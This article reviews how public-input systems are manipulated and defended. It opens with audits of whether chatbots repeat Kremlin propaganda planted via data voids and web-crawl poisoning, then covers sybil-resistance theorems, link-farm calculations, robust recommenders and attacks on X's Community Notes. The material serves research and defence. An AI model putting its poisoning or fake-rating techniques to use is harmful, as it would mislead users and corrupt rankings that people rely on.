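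This is decent evidence that volume alone, even millions of articles a year, doesn't get propaganda into answers on familiar subjects. But the two explanations are compatible, because a manipulator can deliberately fill a void or create one by inventing a story. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but think Pravda doesn't, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the subject. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, also argues that their findings don't contradict NewsGuard's, since both suggest that disinformation does best on obscure subjects.

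Pravda articles also appear in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The audit covered other propaganda sources too, and the researchers could sometimes prompt a major open model to reproduce such material almost word for word. This shows that the model had memorized the text, but not that it repeats the claims when people ask ordinary questions.

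### Newer audits

Audits from 2026 still disagree widely. The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by an EU-sanctioned Russian foundation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, another 31% used them without saying where they came from, and 52% refuted them. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported much higher figures, but it deliberately used questions about topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

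| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims, some in leading or malicious wording | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, mostly narrow | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned foundation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
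| GDI | Subjects with a known data void | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5), 71% (Mistral Large) |

In December 2026, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reported a larger, automated audit. It found that leading chatbots were much less likely to repeat or cite Kremlin propaganda than earlier studies had suggested, especially on general questions about Ukraine. It attributed the earlier overestimates mainly to small sets of questions. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

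The low figures are probably the better guide for somebody who asks an assistant how the war is going. The higher ones may be more relevant to somebody checking a strange rumour they have just seen on social media. That person is likely to ask a narrow question in the rumour's own words, perhaps before any reliable outlet has written about it.

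## Is there a proof that gaming cannot be made impossible?

Yes, for systems that treat strangers alike and respond to what they send. The simplest proof takes only a few lines. Take the small hotel with forty new five-star ratings, which may have come from happy guests or from a seller of fake reviews, and suppose that three things are true:

- Anonymity: the platform's rule looks at the ratings and ignores who sent them.
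- Responsiveness: forty honest ratings like these would move the hotel up the list.
- Copying: a manipulator can produce forty ratings that match the honest ones in every recorded detail.

The platform's log is then identical in both cases, so the rule computes the same list, and the fake ratings move the hotel up exactly as far as honest ones would. Adding chance to the rule doesn't help, because the odds of each possible list are still the same in both cases.

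The argument also applies to fraud filters, since a filter is part of the rule. If the fakes are perfect copies, a filter that removes 90% of them also removes 90% of the honest ratings they imitate. A filter can do better when the copies are imperfect. Suppose the only useful detail in the log is the account's age, and that 70% of fake ratings but 30% of honest ones come from new accounts. Rejecting every rating from a new account then removes 70% of the fakes and 30% of the honest ratings. No other filter that uses only this detail achieves a bigger gap between the two percentages.

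Each premise can fail, with different consequences. If senders aren't anonymous, the platform can give more weight to those it has reason to trust, but somebody has to decide who they are, for example through identity checks. A platform that doesn't respond to ratings is unaffected by fake ones, but it also won't notice when the hotel gets better. A platform can also take a middle course and let strangers move the result only a little.

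Without copying, manipulation becomes harder or more expensive. A booking site might accept ratings only from people who have paid for a room, but an owner who books his own rooms is mostly paying himself. If forty rooms cost $100 each and the site keeps 15%, forty ratings cost him $600.

### Copying a whole network

In the hotel example, the manipulator needs as many fakes as there would be honest ratings. Manipulators can do more when accounts or pages vouch for one another, because fakes can vouch for other fakes. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied rules that turn such a network into scores. Its nodes are people or web pages, and a link from one node to another expresses trust.

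They call a rule symmetric if renaming the nodes changes nothing except the names attached to the scores. A node's score then depends only on its place in the network. Their theorem, which Loiseau (2016) sets out in *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides, is that no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof. In other words, under any such rule there are situations where somebody can improve their rank by creating extra identities. (A rule that gives everyone the same score is an exception, but it ranks nobody.)

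One proof of this has the manipulator copy the whole network. Suppose Mara ranks below Jo. Mara creates a fake twin of every account, including her own and Jo's, and copies all the links between the original accounts. The network now has two identical, unconnected halves. Swapping every account with its twin leaves the network unchanged, so a symmetric rule has to give Jo and the fake Jo the same score. Mara owns the fake Jo, so she now has an account that ranks level with Jo.

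Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) use the same idea in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* to measure how much a manipulator can take. If all the scores add up to 1, one of the two halves must get at least 0.5. That half could be the fake one, so a manipulator could hold half of the total score without acquiring a single real page. Under a symmetric rule, nine fake copies would together get 90% of the total.

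No page in either half links to the other half, so the platform can't tell from the links which half is fake. It would need outside information, such as knowing that one particular page is real. The age of the pages would also help, at least until manipulators began to stockpile old ones, as the people who faked Turkish Twitter trends apparently did with accounts.

In practice, a manipulator does not have to copy the whole web. Loiseau also gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric rules fail even if the manipulator can add only one node.

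### Starting from a trusted node

The proof doesn't apply if the platform starts from a node that it trusts and scores the others by how they connect to it. Such a rule isn't symmetric, because swapping the two halves would put a fake in the trusted node's place. No path leads from the trusted node to the fake half, so every fake scores zero. *Topical TrustRank* describes TrustRank, which applies this idea to the web. People pick a list of highly trustworthy sites, and trust spreads from those sites along their links.

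Loiseau covers two rules of this type. The max-flow rule treats each link as a pipe with a limited capacity, and scores an account by how much could flow to it from the trusted node. Mara can't raise her score by creating accounts, since any flow to them has to pass through her. But she may be able to lower someone else's score. Suppose up to 5 units can reach Mara, and Jo can get all 5 from Mara plus 2 from other people. Jo scores 7 and Mara scores 5. If Mara withdraws her trust in Jo, Jo's score drops to 2 and Mara overtakes her.

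PathRank avoids this problem by ranking accounts by the length of the shortest path of trust from the trusted node. Mara's fakes are always further from that node than she is. She can push down only people whose shortest path runs through her, and they already rank below her. PathRank is therefore fully sybilproof, which shows that a ranking can withstand fake accounts.

Starting from a trusted page skews the ranking, an effect Farach-Colton and colleagues call distortion. They analyse a rule that follows random links from a trusted page and returns there with a fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 15%, the trusted page always gets at least 15% of the total score. In a web of a million equally good pages, that is 150,000 times its fair share. They show that running the calculation from several trusted pages and keeping each page's lowest score removes most of the distortion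 in well-connected networks.

Manipulators can also take over pages that already have a good score. Farach-Colton and colleagues prove that under the 15% rule, manipulators who take over pages with a combined score of x can end up with a total of at most x/0.15, or about 6.7 times as much. They also show that the only rules that never give a manipulator anything are those that give every page outside the trusted list a score of zero, which makes them useless for finding anything new.

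AI assistants that favour reputable websites have a similar weakness, because a manipulator can exploit the reputation of any such site that lets the public post.

### When each fake account can spend its score

A website owner usually wants one page to rank well and doesn't care how the supporting pages do, but a manipulator in a file-sharing network benefits from every fake account with a good score. Members of these networks do work for one another, such as sending files, and they serve members with good records first, so each fake account can claim some work of its own. The max-flow rule offers little protection here, because if Mara scores 5, a hundred fakes behind her could each score 5 as well.

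Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, proved an impossibility theorem for these networks. They assume four things about the scoring rule:

- Accounts that have neither done nor received any work don't affect anyone else's score.
- Apart from the user who is doing the scoring, names don't matter.
- In at least one situation, a single good report from somebody the user has dealt with lifts an unknown account above the default score.
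- Nobody can gain by misreporting how much work they have done or received.

Together, these harmless-looking conditions let a manipulator get work without doing any in return. Suppose Ann has exchanged files with Mara and gives some weight to her reports. A stranger called Kim does 10 units of work for Mara. Mara reports this, and Kim's score rises enough for Ann to do some work for Kim. Now suppose that Kim is a fake account and that Mara made up the 10 units. Ann sees the same report about an equally unknown account, so she does the work. Once the fake account has used up its score, Mara creates another.

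Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a gap in this proof. Ann listens to Mara only because Mara once did real work for her, but Seuken and Parkes had treated the attack as requiring no work. Once that work is counted, the attack brings only a limited gain for the work it requires, so the theorem no longer holds as stated. According to a footnote, Seuken and Parkes agreed.

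However, Stannat and colleagues restore the impossibility result by adding the condition that a second fake account doesn't lower the first one's score. If Mara does 10 units of real work once and each fake can then claim 3 units, four fakes claim 12 units, more than she put in, and a hundred claim 300. Several published rules meet this condition, so the corrected theorem still applies to systems that people have designed.

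Stannat and colleagues prove that Mara's gain can't grow without limit compared with her real work if all the accounts she vouches for get no more in total than one of them would alone, and a few further conditions hold. Unfortunately, honest people who have all worked for the same person must also share what one of them would get alone. The guarantee is also fairly weak, because it would still hold if a manipulator got 50 units back for every unit of work.

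Seuken and Parkes suggest another partial remedy, in which the system recalculates each score with every possible group of up to K accounts left out and keeps the lowest result. This rules out unlimited free gains for anyone with at most K fake accounts, provided that an account's influence depends on the work it has done. But a newcomer then needs good reports from more than K people before anyone will notice them.

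### A link farm in numbers

PageRank, the formula that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, is a symmetric rule, so the theorem applies to it. The formula describes an imaginary person who browses the web forever. With probability c, usually 0.85, she follows a random link on the page she is reading. Otherwise she jumps to a random page among all N pages on the web. A page's score is the share of her time that she spends there:

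score = c × (sum over linking pages of their score ÷ their number of links) + (1 − c)/N

A link farm is a group of pages that exist to raise the score of one target page. Suppose a manipulator creates k helper pages that link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Let t be the target's score and h the score of each helper. Each helper gets 1/k of what the target passes on, while the target gets everything the helpers pass on:

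h = ct/k + (1 − c)/N

t = ckh + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

t = c²t + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

Moving c²t to the left and dividing by 1 − c², which equals (1 − c)(1 + c), leaves

t = (ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target's score is (851/1.85)/N, or about 460/N. The average score is 1/N if every page has at least one link, so the target scores about 460 times the average without any links from real sites. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) prove that no other arrangement of the same helpers would give the target a higher score.

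The target's links back to its helpers raise its score a lot, because they keep the imaginary reader moving between the target and the helpers until she makes a random jump. If the target linked only to outside pages that never led back to the farm, its score would fall to about 128 times the average.

The farm gets all of its score from those random jumps, because every new page has a small chance of being the one she lands on. Its 1,001 pages together score 1,001/N, which is no more than their fair share. The links only move almost half of that to the target. If the jumps led only to trusted pages, the (1 − c)/N terms would disappear from both equations, leaving t = c²t, which is true only if t is zero.

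Manipulators can also gain by working together. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show that two farms do better if their targets link to each other and drop the links back to their helpers. By their formula, two farms with 1,000 helpers each would raise both targets from 460 to 851 times the average.

These numbers don't predict positions in today's search results. The average web page is very obscure, so a page with 460 times its score may still score lower than a popular site, and search engines combine link scores with many other signals. A thousand pages that all link to the same place are also easy to spot.

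### What voting theory adds

A ranking that depends on public input is a bit like an election, and a well-known impossibility result about elections is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It applies to any rule that picks one winner without chance, where at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any order. Under any such rule, either one voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

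For example, suppose four people vote for hotel A, four for hotel B and one for hotel C, and A wins ties. If the person who voted for C prefers B to A, she should have voted for B.

This theorem holds even without fake accounts, so a platform couldn't get around it by checking identities. But it applies only loosely to rankings learned from data. It assumes that voters care about a shared result and could have any preferences about it. Most people who click on a hotel want a room and don't care what other people see. A recommender also shows different results to different users. The theorem proves only that a voter can gain by lying in some situation, which may be rare or hard to recognise.

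A site can remove the incentive to rate dishonestly if every user wants the displayed rating to be as close as possible to their own opinion. *False-Name-Proof Recommendations in Social Networks* (Brill, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an item with an average rating of 2.7 and a user who thinks it deserves a 4. She can bring the average closer to 4 by giving it a 5. If the site displays the median instead, exaggerating doesn't help her, because 4 and 5 are both above the median.

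The median offers much less protection against fake accounts. If the ratings are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, the median is 2. The person who gave the 5 can add two more 5s from fake accounts and raise the median to 4. A rule is called false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting again under invented names. Brill and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that no reasonable rule is false-name-proof unless the problem has some further structure.

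In 2008, Vincent Conitzer showed how little a voting rule can respond to voters' preferences if it is false-name-proof, meaning that no one can gain by voting more than once. He considered rules that treat all options alike and never make a voter worse off for taking part. The most responsive false-name-proof rule of this kind picks two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, it wins. Otherwise the rule tosses a coin, even if only one voter in a million disagrees, because the other votes might all come from one person.

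That result is more relevant to ratings and clicks than Gibbard–Satterthwaite is, because platforms face the same difficulty. If a platform can't tell fake accounts from honest ones, any rule that stops fake accounts from outvoting one honest user, however many there are, also stops any number of honest users from outvoting her.

Brill and colleagues use friendships to limit the influence of fake accounts. A site could show each user the median of her friends' ratings, which is false-name-proof as long as she doesn't befriend fake accounts. Few of her friends will have rated any particular hotel, though, so they also designed a rule that uses ratings from people beyond her friends in the network. They require that nobody can reduce another person's weight by creating fake accounts.

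This requirement forces the rule to ignore some real people. Suppose Ben is connected to the user only through Ann, Ann has rated the hotel, and Ben's rating has a weight of 1%. Ann could create 100 fake accounts with the same connections as Ben. Ben must keep at least 1%, and each fake must get the same weight as Ben, so the total would be at least 101%. Ben's weight must therefore be zero, even if he is real and Ann has never created a fake account.

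Recommenders that rely on similarity, such as collaborative filtering, don't get the protection that friendships provide. They resemble a trusted-node rule because they start from the user's own ratings, but a fake account can become a user's nearest neighbour just by copying her tastes. It can't become her friend unless she accepts it.

Sometimes the rules of a transaction are enough to protect it from fake identities. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so placing extra bids under other names can only raise the price. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a single item, this is the only auction of its type that always sells to somebody, treats bidders alike, encourages honest bids and is sybilproof, meaning that nobody gains by using extra identities. A lottery is not sybilproof because people can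 enter twice. The auction works because a bid commits the bidder to pay, so it could protect an advertising slot but not a star rating, which involves no payment.

### What the theorems rule out and what they leave open

The elementary argument shows that manipulators can move a system in their favour if it treats unknown senders alike, responds to enough honest input from them, and accepts only input that manipulators can copy. Most systems that learn from the public meet the first two conditions at least roughly, so making them impossible to manipulate would require input that manipulators cannot copy.

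Cheng and Friedman's theorem is about fake identities, and it allows sybilproof rankings if the platform has somebody to trust at the start. But sybilproof rankings don't help against real people who coordinate. If a company asks 500 employees to rate its product from their own accounts, a sybilproof rule may count all 500 ratings because none of the accounts is fake.

The theorems also establish very little about how large the effect of manipulation is or what it costs. The copying proof assumes fake pages are free, but a manipulator who pays $1 for each of 1,000 helper pages may find that a higher score isn't worth $1,000. A platform could make the same farm less effective by limiting how much score new pages can pass on. The theorems also don't show that real manipulators escape detection, since that depends on how good their copies are. The fake tweets in Turkey, for example, were easy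 to recognise.

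## How far can design limit the damage?

Despite the impossibility theorems, engineers can build systems with a proven limit on the total damage that a fixed number of fake accounts can do, or on the average damage to each user's recommendations. Most of these guarantees protect much less against someone who only wants to move a single item. These systems also tend to be slower to trust honest newcomers.

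### Accounts that earn their influence

The Influence Limiter gives a new account almost no influence and lets it gain more by improving predictions. As Resnick and Sami explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), the system records how far each rating moves the prediction for a particular user. If that user later rates the same item, the system can check whether the move made the prediction better or worse. An account's credit is a small starting allowance, plus the prediction error it has removed, minus the error it has added. The system scales down each new rating so that the credit can't fall below zero, even if the rating is completely wrong.

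For example, suppose a system predicts the chance that Alice will like a film. Its error is the square of the gap between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if she likes the film and 0 if she doesn't. The prediction starts at 0.5, so the error will be 0.25 either way. A new account with a credit of 0.001 gives the film the top rating. The system raises the prediction only to 0.501, because if Alice dislikes the film, the error will rise by about 0.001, which is all the credit the account has. If she likes it, the error falls to 0.249 and the account's credit doubles to about 0.002, but if she doesn't, the account loses its credit. An account that is right about 11 such films in a row earns enough credit to move a prediction from 0.5 to 1.

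If every account starts with an allowance of c/n, none can do more than c/n of net damage, so n fake accounts can do at most c in total. In the example, a thousand fake accounts could add at most 1 to the total error across all of Alice's films. This limit holds no matter how few raters are honest. Resnick and Sami also show that a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best to rate honestly.

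But the limit applies to net damage, so a manipulator can still do some harm. A fake account could rate 11 films correctly and then use its credit to raise a bad one from 0.5 to 1. Alice's recommendations would still be slightly better overall than without the account, but the manipulator would have promoted the film. The proof also covers only the immediate effect of each rating. A manipulator might choose ratings that distort recommendations later, when other people's ratings arrive, and Resnick and Sami leave that problem open.

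### Why honest ratings go to waste

The Influence Limiter also discards much of what honest newcomers contribute. In the example, even a perfect judge of Alice's taste has to be right 11 times before their ratings count in full. Keeping the same limit on total damage against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand would require an allowance a thousand times smaller, so the judge would need about ten more doublings, or 21 correct ratings in total. In general, Resnick and Sami prove that the information the system discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c).

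They also prove that no other design can do fundamentally better. In the worst case, any system with the same robustness must discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that grows with log(n/c), because some fake accounts will be right by luck. If 1,024 fake accounts guess at random whether Alice will like each film, on average one of them will be right about the first ten. A system that fully trusted anyone with ten correct ratings would trust that account too. To avoid this, the system has to require more correct ratings from everyone, including honest raters, because their records look the same. If a manipulator can create unlimited accounts, some will match any record, so a robust system would have to ignore everyone.

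A simpler approach is to permanently limit how much any one identity can change the odds of each outcome. Wagman and Conitzer proposed this on the assumption that a fake identity costs something, and Resnick and Sami compare it with their own method. Suppose hotels A and B compete for the top place on a list. A starts with a 50% chance of winning and gains 0.1 percentage points for each vote by which it leads. If the top place is worth $1,000 to A's owner, an extra vote is worth $1, and he won't pay $2 for a fake account. But the limit applies to honest votes too, so if a hundred more honest guests vote for A than for B, A's chance rises only to 60%. And if the top place is worth $100,000, each extra vote is worth $100, which makes fake accounts profitable again.

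### Letting a user's own ratings expose the fakes

Some recommenders can absorb a lot of false data because each user's own ratings gradually reveal which data to trust. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied a class of recommenders that they call linear. A linear recommender learns how likely each possible combination of tastes is. What it learns from honest and fake data together is a weighted average of what it would learn from each alone. If a share r of the data is fake:

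combined model = (1 − r) × honest model + r × fake model

As Alice rates more films, it becomes clearer that the honest model describes her better, and the recommender gives the fake one less weight. Yan and Van Roy prove that if n is the number of films she has rated (rather than the number of fake accounts, as before), then

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Distortion here means the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the fake data. The divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero if they are identical.

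The formula comes from considering Alice's whole history. Because the honest model is part of the average, the combined model gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest model gives it. The logarithm of the honest model's probability divided by the combined model's is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)). The total divergence over her history has the same limit, however many films she rates, so the average per film over n films is at most ln(1/(1 − r))/n.

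If 10% of the data is fake and Alice has rated 20 films, the bound is 0.105/20, or about 0.005. If half the data is fake and she has rated five films, it is 0.693/5, or about 0.14. Halving each bound and taking the square root limits the typical (root-mean-square) shift in a predicted rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, to about 0.05 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. If the system only predicts likes and dislikes, its accuracy can't fall by more than about 5 and 26 percentage points. A recommender that would otherwise be right 80% of the time would still be right at least about 75% of the time in the first case, but only 54% is guaranteed in the second, which is little better than guessing at random.

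A manipulator who floods the system with fake accounts weakens the guarantee, but only gradually. If 90% of the data were fake, Alice would have to rate about 460 films, instead of 22, to keep the typical shift below about 0.05.

Nearest-neighbour methods don't have this protection, because a wrong prediction doesn't remove the fake neighbours that caused it. Yan and Van Roy construct an example in which honest users agree about every film but leave some unrated. The manipulator copies each honest profile and fills the gaps with false ratings. A copy matches a user's past ratings just as well as the original does, so it remains a neighbour however many films the user rates. When the system predicts a rating for a film that the original left unrated, the copy supplies a false rating. With half the data fake, the typical distortion stays at about 0.24.

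Yan and Van Roy also tested the theory on ratings of 500 films by 5,000 Netflix users. They used 4,000 of the users as honest training data and added between 444 and 4,000 fake profiles that promoted half the films. Kernel density estimation, a linear method, stayed within the bound, as did naive Bayes, which behaves like a linear method when there is enough data of the right kind. The nearest-neighbour method far exceeded the bound. The robust methods were reasonably accurate but not competitive with Netflix's own system, and Yan and Van Roy did not recommend using them as they stood. The proof does not cover the neural recommenders that many services now use.

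The bound also applies to the average over many films, so it offers weak protection for any one of them. With 10% fake data, raising one film's predicted chance of a like from 50% to about 72% would be within the bound, provided that all of Alice's other predictions stayed accurate. A manipulator might not be able to shift a linear method's prediction that far.

### Taking a vote among thousands of recommenders

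*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that can make any recommender provably robust by training it many times on different random groups of users. The researchers typically trained 100,000 small recommenders, each on 200 of the 943 users in the MovieLens-100k dataset. Each recommender suggested one film to each of its 200 users. PORE then recommended to each user the ten films suggested to them most often.

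A fake account can influence only the groups that include it. If a manipulator adds one account, about 21% of the groups will contain it. With five fake accounts, about 30% of the groups contain none, but with 28, fewer than 1 in 500 groups contain none. Smaller groups are less likely to include a fake account, but recommenders trained on smaller groups are less accurate.

Jia and colleagues use the vote counts to calculate a number r for each user. At least r of the user's recommendations are guaranteed to come from a chosen set, such as their original top ten, whatever ratings a given number of fake accounts submit. This holds even if the manipulator knows all the genuine ratings and how the recommender works. Because the method samples groups instead of training on every possible one, the calculation can be wrong, but the researchers set the chance of any error across all users at no more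 than 0.1%.

This robustness barely reduced accuracy when nobody attacked. On MovieLens-100k, 33.3% of PORE's top ten recommendations were films that the user had rated in the held-back data, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version of the same recommender. On the larger MovieLens-1M dataset, the figures were 26.3% for PORE and 27.0% for the ordinary version. With a second type of recommender, PORE did slightly better than the ordinary version on both datasets. An earlier method, designed for classifiers and adapted to recommendations, could guarantee nothing on the 10-million-rating dataset with even one fake account.

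PORE guarantees that a minimum number of a user's original recommendations will stay, but it does not keep every manipulated one out. If it guarantees eight of Alice's ten, a manipulator could still take the other two places. Jia and colleagues say they have not proved a limit on how many people see an item that a manipulator wants to promote. Such a limit would be more relevant to most sellers. The calculation also assumes that the existing ratings have not already been manipulated. When fake accounts make up a large share of users, such as 49%, the guaranteed number, r, may fall to zero.

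### Learning which strangers to trust

DSybil, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2009, lets each user learn whose votes are useful. It gives more weight to people who voted for things the user later liked, and looks for new voters mainly when the trusted ones can't help. It works well if a few honest people vote on many good items, because a user who finds one of these people can rely on their votes for a long time.

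Such methods need the same people to give useful advice repeatedly. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) addresses a harder problem, in which only a handful of people know anything about each decision and two users may share no acquaintances. The tradeoff is a weaker limit on the damage each fake account can do.

Suppose the decisions are about restaurants. For each user and restaurant, a central program stores the probability that it will approve a visit. Every probability starts at 1. After each visit, the user reports how it went, and the program adjusts the probabilities for many pairs of users and restaurants at once. Over time, it learns which visits to approve.

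The guarantee holds for every group of honest users, even if different groups have incompatible tastes. Each group does nearly as well as if its members had known from the start which restaurants suited them and had gone only to those. With N participants and T visits, and payoffs between −ρ and ρ, the group's total loss compared with that ideal grows at most in proportion to

ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3)

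If T grows a thousandfold and N stays the same, the loss grows only a hundredfold, so the average loss per visit falls by a factor of ten. The later conference version, also called *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), describes a system that works even if most users are malicious and the restaurants' quality changes over time.

The result is unusually general, but Christiano called the 2014 protocol "far from practical". In a simple setting where people do each other favours, the proof gave a useful guarantee only after tens of thousands of interactions per user. The protocol assumes that interactions happen one at a time and that honest users report truthfully, even though they could gain in the short run by understating how well things went. It also only approves or rejects a proposed restaurant visit and doesn't identify the best restaurant.

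Fake accounts created in bulk remain a problem because each one can add to the loss. Christiano acknowledged that the 2014 limits were too loose to deter someone who can create many accounts, and suggested that new users could pay a deposit to cover any damage they do.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is one of the few manipulation-resistant designs used on a very large service. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta uses a similar algorithm, and TikTok and Google have introduced comparable systems.

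The core of the algorithm resembles the recommenders that learn factors for users and items. A rating of 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful, and the algorithm predicts each one as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and i_u is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n. The algorithm learns both viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, and in practice they usually correspond to political orientation. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain. To appear publicly, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other checks.

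When it fits these numbers, the algorithm penalises a large i_n five times as heavily as a large f_n, so where possible it attributes support for a note to the raters' shared viewpoint. Suppose a thousand raters of average generosity, all with a viewpoint of −0.5, mark a note as helpful and nobody else rates it. With roughly X's settings, and with the raters' own numbers held fixed, i_n reaches only about 0.29 and the note stays hidden. If the raters are evenly split between −0.5 and 0.5, 14 unanimous ratings are enough to bring i_n to 0.40. A manipulator therefore needs accounts that appear to belong to both camps.

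This protection delays many good notes. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that about 9% of notes on X become public, on average 26 hours after the post. Among notes that failed only the i_n test, about a third had sufficiently favourable ratings but too few of them. Of the notes with too few ratings that were at least 180 days old, 44% received none from established raters after the first day.

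### Can manipulators fake the agreement?

In simulations, fake accounts can pose as users with opposing viewpoints on X's Community Notes, because the algorithm estimates viewpoints from ratings and a manipulator can choose what to rate. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested this using X's public data. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI. The team simulated 100 fake accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes as somebody with a chosen viewpoint would. The algorithm assigned these accounts viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4. If accounts across that range then support the same note, the algorithm treats their votes as agreement between opposing camps.

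The researchers then calculated how often fewer than ten extra ratings could raise a hidden note's score above 0.40:

| Notes with a score below | Fake viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Fake viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated unhelpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues emphasise the 10.7% figure, but 7.0% is more realistic because it uses only the range their fake accounts reached. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from such a small attack, while more than a quarter of all notes below the threshold were vulnerable.

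The researchers put the cost of ten false ratings at $30.50, almost all of it for phone plans, because X requires a verified phone number. This leaves out the 100 ratings that each account needs to establish its viewpoint, which would add $50 at the researchers' estimate of five cents per rating. The total of $80.50 is still very low, and a manipulator could reuse the accounts.

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. With the raters' numbers fixed, the algorithm in effect fits a straight line to the ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis, and the note's score, i_n, is the line's height at zero. If a note has high ratings from a cluster of people at −0.5, a low rating from someone at −1 tilts the line upwards to the right, which raises its height at zero.

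These results apply only to the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, checks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. A note that becomes public also attracts more raters, who may vote it down again. Exposure can have the opposite effect on search suggestions, by bringing clicks that keep a planted suggestion in place.

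As part of the research, X added a further check, in which it asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note and recalculates the score from their ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the overall score, the note stays hidden. A manipulator can no longer rely on their accounts being able to rate the target. If X samples 1% of contributors, the manipulator would need about a hundred times as many accounts, which raises the estimated cost from $30 to about $3,000. This is a substantial improvement, but a political campaign could easily afford $3,000. The study doesn't report an attack on the complete system with the new check in place.

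### Suppressing notes

Manipulators may also want to keep accurate notes hidden. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters voted against every helpful note from one political side and otherwise behaved normally. When they made up about 20% of raters, none of the helpful notes they targeted became public, and notes from the other side were unaffected. In more polarised conditions, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

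X filters out raters who often disagree with the final decisions, but this fails once a group is large enough to change those decisions. In a related simulation where bad raters targeted helpful notes from both sides without coordinating, the filter stopped working when they made up about 12% of raters.

X's public data contained about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 people. The simulation assumes that the bad raters can recognise helpful notes. Suppressing one side's notes across the whole platform would therefore be much harder than moving one borderline note. Even without manipulators, the algorithm left 30–40% of the helpful notes in the simulation unpublished.

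Making content harder to suppress can also make it easier to promote. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong as those of five previously published notes on each of eight measures, such as support and opposition from each side. The note must also still qualify after one more opposing rating with the maximum possible weight. Laprevotte proves that no single added rating can undo the decision as long as the raters' estimated viewpoints and the set of earlier notes stay fixed.

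In offline tests, adding this rule to X's system reduced the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But the share that five accounts could promote rose from 4.0% to 17.7%, because the system publishes notes on less evidence under the rule, so manipulators have less to fake. Adding an extra margin against false support makes this increase smaller, but the system then publishes fewer notes and takes longer to publish them.

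Laprevotte also cites a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, as concluding that Meta's version was too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand to more countries.

### Newcomers, new items and planted text

The guarantees are weakest where data are thin:

| System | Honest newcomers | New items | Reported use on a large service |
|---|---|---|---|
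| Influence Limiter | Have almost no influence at first | Count towards the limit on total damage, with no separate protection | None |
| Linear recommenders | Get accurate predictions only after rating perhaps 20 items | Protected only on average | None |
| PORE | Get no recommendations until they are in the training data | A promoted new item can take any place that the guarantee leaves open | None |
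| Christiano's protocol | Can interact from the start | Can reach users from the start, who bear the cost of finding out which are bad | None |
| Community Notes | Need a rating history before the algorithm can estimate their viewpoint | Stay hidden until they have enough ratings | X, with a similar algorithm at Meta |

Community Notes is also the only system in the table without a proved limit on manipulation. X can use it partly because hidden notes do little obvious harm to X. A shop that hid 91% of its new products until enough people from opposing camps had rated them would lose a lot of sales.

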